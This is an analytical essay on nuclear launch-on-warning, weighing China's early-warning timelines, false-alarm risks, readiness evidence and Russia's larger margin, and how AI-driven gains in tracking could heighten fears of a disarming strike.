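Missiles in silos can't be hidden, but they can be launched before an attack lands. The Pentagon thinks China is preparing to do this, under the name "early warning counterstrike". China would have to detect the attack, tell its leaders, get their decision, send the order, and fire the missiles in time for them to get clear of the silos.

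An ICBM would take about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China. Kristensen and Korda quote a Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can check the alert only once the warheads rise above the horizon. America's first radars of this type gave about 15 minutes' warning. The table assumes the same for China, and allows three minutes to deliver and verify the order, two to fire the missiles, and two for them to get clear.

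| Minutes after the enemy's launch | Satellites only | Satellites, then radar |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Radar confirms the attack | – | 15 |
| Latest time to send the order | 23 | 23 |
| Latest time to fire | 28 | 28 |
| First warheads land | 30 | 30 |
| Time left for the decision | 19 | 8 |

*Illustrative figures.*

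Waiting for the radar would use 11 of the 19 minutes available for a decision, leaving 8. In a 2006 study that Pimpale cites, Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to assess such a warning and respond. If Chinese leaders needed as long, they would have to act on the satellite warning alone or risk losing the missiles.

A missile from a nearby submarine would leave much less time. Pimpale estimates that it could reach even targets well inland in about ten minutes. Sending the order, firing and getting clear would still take seven minutes, so China would have to issue the order within three minutes of the enemy launch, about when the first alert reached the command centre. Launch on warning works best against a slow attack, so an enemy planning a disarming strike would try to attack quickly.

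### How a false alarm gets through

Russia and the United States treat an attack as real only after two independent kinds of sensor, satellites and radars, have detected it, and China seems to be building a similar system. Suppose the satellites and the radars each gave one ten-minute false alarm a year. If the errors were independent, the two false alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But if one in a hundred satellite false alarms came from a fault that also affected the radar reports, such as bad software in the command centre, both would report a false attack at the same time about once a century.

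Some past failures were of this shared kind. Around 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, was told in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling President Carter when he got a second call saying it was a false alarm. Accounts differ on whether the cause was an exercise tape in the wrong computer or a faulty chip. In either case, a second radar would have helped little if its reports went through the same computer. The satellite warning that Petrov dismissed in 1983 was caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Radar could have contradicted that warning, but only later.

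A sensor can also cause alarm by failing. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American early-warning radars, and commanders briefly suspected Soviet jamming. Zhang reports in *Solar fury blinds China's stealth-detecting radar, inspiring cosmic early warning network* that a solar storm temporarily shut down a Chinese long-range radar used to detect ballistic missiles. In a crisis, officers might mistake such a failure for the start of an attack. Acton (2018) warns that in a conventional war, the United States might bomb an early-warning radar for some limited purpose, and China or Russia might conclude that a strike on its nuclear forces was next.

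China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. If it launched on a false alarm, it would break that promise even though everyone involved believed they were keeping it.

### How far China has moved

China has been acquiring missile-warning equipment. In February 2021 it launched a satellite that outside observers believed was for missile warning (Clark 2021, *China launches military satellite toward geostationary orbit*). By early 2025 it probably had five such satellites. Its missile brigades now practise holding a battalion ready for rapid launch. In one exercise in November 2021, officers told a unit that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to fire from where they stood. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

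Pimpale quotes a Chinese military text that says China can retaliate once it has confirmed an enemy launch, before the warheads explode. This shows that military planners consider launch on warning permissible, but not that the leadership has adopted it as standing policy.

The best evidence against a full shift is SIPRI's estimate that China has deployed perhaps 34 of its 620 warheads and keeps the rest in storage. Analysts describe six stages of alert between ordinary readiness and a launch order, during which units do much of their preparation. That works if a crisis builds over days, but a crew cannot collect a warhead from a mountain depot in 23 minutes. Kristensen and colleagues add that China might want faster missiles simply so that it can disperse and fire them quickly in a crisis, without relying on a warning.

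Xi may also be reluctant to release more warheads from storage because he has reason to distrust both his generals and the silos. He has removed a series of senior officers, including the heads of the missile force, in corruption investigations. American intelligence found that some silo lids didn't work properly, and satellite images later showed covers over more than 30 silos, probably for repairs.

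On this evidence, China is building the ability to fire part of its force on warning but still keeps most of it at low readiness. The United States has long had the same ability without relying on it. In 1997 a White House official said American policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating.

### What a poorer state can't copy

Launch on warning requires sensors that can detect an incoming attack, missiles with warheads already fitted, and communications fast enough to connect the two. It also requires enough distance from enemy launchers to leave time to respond, and no government can acquire that. Pakistan is too close to India, whose missiles could arrive within minutes. North Korea is far from the continental United States, but American submarines and South Korean missile units can fire from close by. It also has no early-warning satellites and still has many liquid-fuelled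 missiles. Russia or China might agree to share warnings with North Korea, but a missile fired from 500 kilometres away would still leave it little time to respond.

A frightened government without good sensors may act on weaker evidence, such as aircraft taking off, a dead telephone line or a report that its enemy's leaders have gone to their bunkers. Firing on such evidence is closer to pre-emption than to launch on warning, and much more likely to be a mistake.

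Britain and France don't need launch on warning as long as their submarines at sea stay hidden, because a captain can wait a day to find out what happened and still have all his missiles. The United States could wait for explosions before retaliating partly for the same reason. China has less freedom to wait because its submarines are noisy, which may be one reason it wants land-based missiles that it can launch faster.

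Building more warheads is easier to copy, as North Korea is showing, but it takes years. Kristensen and colleagues cite estimates that in 2023 China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, potentially enough for around 1,000 warheads. Building many more would require producing more of this material. Even with China's industrial capacity, five years passed between the start of work on the silos and the Pentagon's report that China had loaded a hundred of them. A state that hears during a crisis that its launchers are visible can't expand its arsenal in time.

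Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal might leave China's leaders less worried about losing it and less likely to overreact. Unlike predelegation, enlarging the arsenal doesn't require them to trust more officers. But rivals respond to such growth. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and Korda think the United States may now put more warheads on its missiles. If it did, China's new silos would be easier to destroy than when construction began.

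### Russia's margin for error

Russia has thousands of warheads, and it has bombers as well as missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines. In 2006, when Russia's forces were in poor condition, Lieber and Press counted 799 points that an American attack would have to hit, even if it caught Russia at low alert. They calculated that this would take 2,890 warheads, over 1,100 more than the United States deploys today. Better accuracy would reduce the number of warheads needed, but an attacker would still have to succeed against hundreds of targets at nearly the same time.

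Russia's size also protects its launchers once they leave their bases. By Clary's method, an attacker would need about 1,500 aircraft in the air to cover the whole country, compared with eleven for North Korea. A real search could skip the large parts of Russia that have few roads, but no air force could keep even half that many aircraft circling over the country.

Russia can tolerate losses that would cripple a small nuclear force. Ukrainian drone attacks in 2025 cut its fleet of long-range bombers from about 67 to 60. Russia spread the remaining bombers over more bases, but it could still retaliate with its submarines and land-based missiles, which carry most of its deployed long-range warheads. If Pakistan lost seven launchers in a day, out of the 50 it has for one of its longest-range missiles, it would have much more reason than Russia to doubt its deterrent.

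The Soviet Union also found a way to retaliate without hurrying. Its planners generally preferred to absorb an attack first, partly because their radars stood on Soviet territory and would confirm a satellite warning too late. They believed enough silos and mobile launchers would survive. To guard against decapitation, they had Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership was dead or silent. According to Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, planners briefly considered making the system fully automatic but thought the risk of accidental war was too great.

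A leader who trusts a system like Perimeter has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because killing him won't prevent retaliation. But the system is useful only if there are missiles left to fire. North Korea could build and staff a bunker far more easily than it could ensure that enough of its launchers survived the first hour.

Russia now seems less willing to wait for an attack to land. Its 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use if it has reliable information that a massive air and missile attack has been launched and is crossing its border. It has six of ten planned new warning satellites, and its radars now cover all the approaches to the country. Pimpale suspects that Russia, like the other major powers, would probably still wait for at least one explosion before a full retaliatory strike. Russia can take that chance because the first explosion would destroy only a small part of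 its force.

### The targets that matter most

All this makes Russia and China harder to disarm, but they may still be more afraid. A country with a large lead in AI would gain most from disarming them, so they may think an attack more likely. Suppose Kim thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States could destroy all his weapons, and a 2% chance that it would attack if it could. He would then put the chance of a disarming attack at 0.6%. If Xi puts the first chance at only 10% but the second at 8%, because of Taiwan and the contest for global leadership, his estimate is 0.8%.

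The second number could just as well be lower for China than for North Korea. An American president would risk far more by attacking China, since a failed strike could bring hundreds of warheads in return. South Korea also has a public plan to destroy North Korea's missiles and kill its leader, and no country has a similar public plan for China.

Even if Xi was more afraid to begin with, the same news about AI would raise Kim's fear more, because a modest improvement in tracking matters far more to a small force. Xi would need to believe in a much larger breakthrough, or several at once, for his fear to rise as sharply.

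Large arsenals have looked vulnerable before, when several technologies advanced at once. In 1983 a secret American study found that, on generous assumptions, a new, more accurate missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy could also track many Soviet submarines at the time. An AI system that improved tracking, missile defence and cyberattacks on command networks all at once could worry Moscow or Beijing for the same reason.

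A mistaken reaction by China would also do more damage than one by North Korea. A North Korean officer acting on a false report might fire one missile or a few. If China put warheads on the missiles in its desert silos and planned to fire them on warning of an attack, a single mistaken order could launch more than a hundred at once.
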